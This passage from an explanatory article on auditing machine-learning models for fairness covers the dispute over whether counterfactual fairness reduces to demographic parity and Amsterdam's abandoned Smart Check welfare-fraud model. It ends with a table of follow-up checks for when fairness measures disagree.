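| Selection on the label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on the inputs | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, only the matching gap is close to zero. A model can therefore be counterfactually fair and still have a large gap on a metric that doesn't suit the data.

The matches depend on three strong assumptions: nothing influences both the group and the person's other features, no two effects cancel out exactly, and the link between group and label comes entirely from the fault in the data. The invented company would violate the third assumption if schools gave Group A more practice with software and the job really required it. Hair length violates the first, which is why the results for the photographs were different.

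### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter base their claim that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity on two theorems. One states that every counterfactually fair model selects people at equal rates across groups, because such a model bases its decisions on background factors, such as a person's interest in software, that they assume are independent of group. If this theorem holds, a checker could treat unequal selection rates as proof that a model is not counterfactually fair.

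The other theorem goes in the opposite direction and uses a trick. The proof takes any model with equal selection rates and treats its output as the person's background factor. It then defines a new model that returns that factor. Changing the person's group doesn't change the factor, so the decision can't change. Rosenblatt and Witter say openly that they chose the causal model themselves, and they acknowledge earlier work showing that equal selection rates don't guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone else specifies the causal model.

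Ricardo Silva, one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva accepts the first theorem only in the special case where the background factors are independent of the group. A model may also use something that is correlated with the group but not caused by it, as hair length was in the photographs. Suppose members of Group B more often come from a certain region, and the network marks down applicants from there. If group membership doesn't cause where people come from, the network can be counterfactually fair and still select the groups at different rates.

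Kusner and colleagues had already listed conditions under which their definition leads to equal selection rates. The dispute is about how often those conditions hold.

Silva rejects the second theorem because it treats a number the model calculated as if it were a real cause in the person's life. In one counterexample, a network compares each applicant with their own group and invites anyone who scores at least half a standard deviation above the group's average. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the network invites about 31% of each group, so demographic parity holds.

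A member of Group B who scores one standard deviation above their group's average gets an invitation. Whether they would also have got one as a member of Group A depends on how closely a person's position in one group matches the position they would have had in the other. If the match is perfect, they would still get an invitation. If the correlation is 0.5, they would on average be half a standard deviation above Group A's average, and their chance of an invitation would be 50%. We can't estimate this correlation from any data, because we never observe the same person in both groups.

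Silva has the better argument about what can be proved, but Rosenblatt and Witter make a useful practical point. Under the simple causal models common in this research, a large gap in selection rates is evidence against counterfactual fairness.

Failing a counterfactual fairness test may not mean that the decision-maker did anything wrong. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if nothing influences both sex and the other variables, counterfactual fairness at Berkeley requires equal overall admission rates for men and women. The university would then fail even if every department treated men and women identically, because women applied more often to competitive departments. A reviewer who thinks department choice is a fair reason for the gap needs a definition of fairness that exempts it.

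### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for welfare applications shows what can happen when several methods disagree. The city began work in 2019 on Smart Check, which was meant to select applications for closer investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, so being wrongly flagged was a real burden. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project using interviews and city documents.

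Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which is easier to inspect than a deep network, but the same fairness checks apply to both. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, including assets and earlier benefits. The city left out nationality, gender and age.

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

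| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row shows a disparity in the opposite direction from the other rows, as in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose to measure fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

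That choice made the bias look milder. Based on the figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had the label "worth investigating", compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the city had brought the second row down to 13.7% for both groups, it would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch people who did not need investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. The labels were also doubtful because they came from caseworkers' past judgements.

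The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at nearly twice the rate of people with Western ones.

To correct this, the data scientists reweighted the past cases used in training. Among people worth investigating, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the others, and they did the reverse among people not worth investigating. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, as did one the city had not examined, between parents and other applicants.

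### The council's objections and the pilot

Amsterdam had also consulted people the model would affect. Its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. After hearing the council's criticism, the city used fewer features and dropped age, but the council still opposed the project. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

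Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, argued that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes, and that bias against these subgroups would be hard to detect.

The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model. The bias changed direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the pilot that November.

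Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra flags, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias shifted to different groups. The correction may have worked on the old cases but gone too far on new ones.

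Chance may also have contributed. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 3.3 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.08. The actual split and error rate could make the evidence stronger or weaker.

In its public Algorithm Register entry for *Researchworthiness*, the city still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry also lists the model as out of use. The claim may have been accurate for the earlier tests, but it doesn't describe the pilot.

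The council was right to doubt that the model would be fair, but its main objection did not depend on the bias figures. Even if the model had wrongly flagged people in every group at the same rate, the city would still have had to decide whether to score every applicant to find a few frauds. Stopping the pilot did not resolve the question of bias either, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

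### What to check next

When two methods disagree, a checker should first rule out simple explanations. The sample may be too small, people may be in the wrong groups, or the edits may have changed more than intended. If the methods still disagree, the pattern suggests where to look. In the single-vendor hiring study, for example, the overall ratio for Black applicants looked acceptable, but the models for dozens of positions failed the four-fifths rule. The rows below can overlap.

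| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Group gap without flips | Base rates differ; the label is biased; the model relies on proxies that the swap left in place, such as schooling or hair length | Compare error rates; compare the label with another measure of the outcome; change the suspected proxies too and count the flips again |
| Flips without a group gap | Flips in opposite directions cancel out; another feature offsets the effect of the markers; the outputs vary at random | Count gains and losses separately; rerun unchanged inputs and swap names within a group; split the results by job, age and sex |
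| Clean numbers, but reviewers object | Nobody measured the harm they have in mind; the test had too little power; the reviewers are biased; they object to using a model at all | Turn each objection into something to count, and test it on new data; show reviewers the cases with the markers changed; refer objections to the model's purpose to whoever can cancel it |
| Reviewers approve, but the numbers are bad | Reviewers saw only one version of each case; they share the model's bias; the gap comes from base rates, chance or a faulty edit | Show both versions side by side without the model's decisions; plant cases with known errors; repeat the measurement on new data and inspect the edits |
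| Clean before launch, biased in use | The applicants or the threshold changed; the correction fitted old data too closely; the first result was luck | Test the exact model and threshold on recent applicants; compare the new gap with its confidence interval; limit the model's effect on people until the result holds up |
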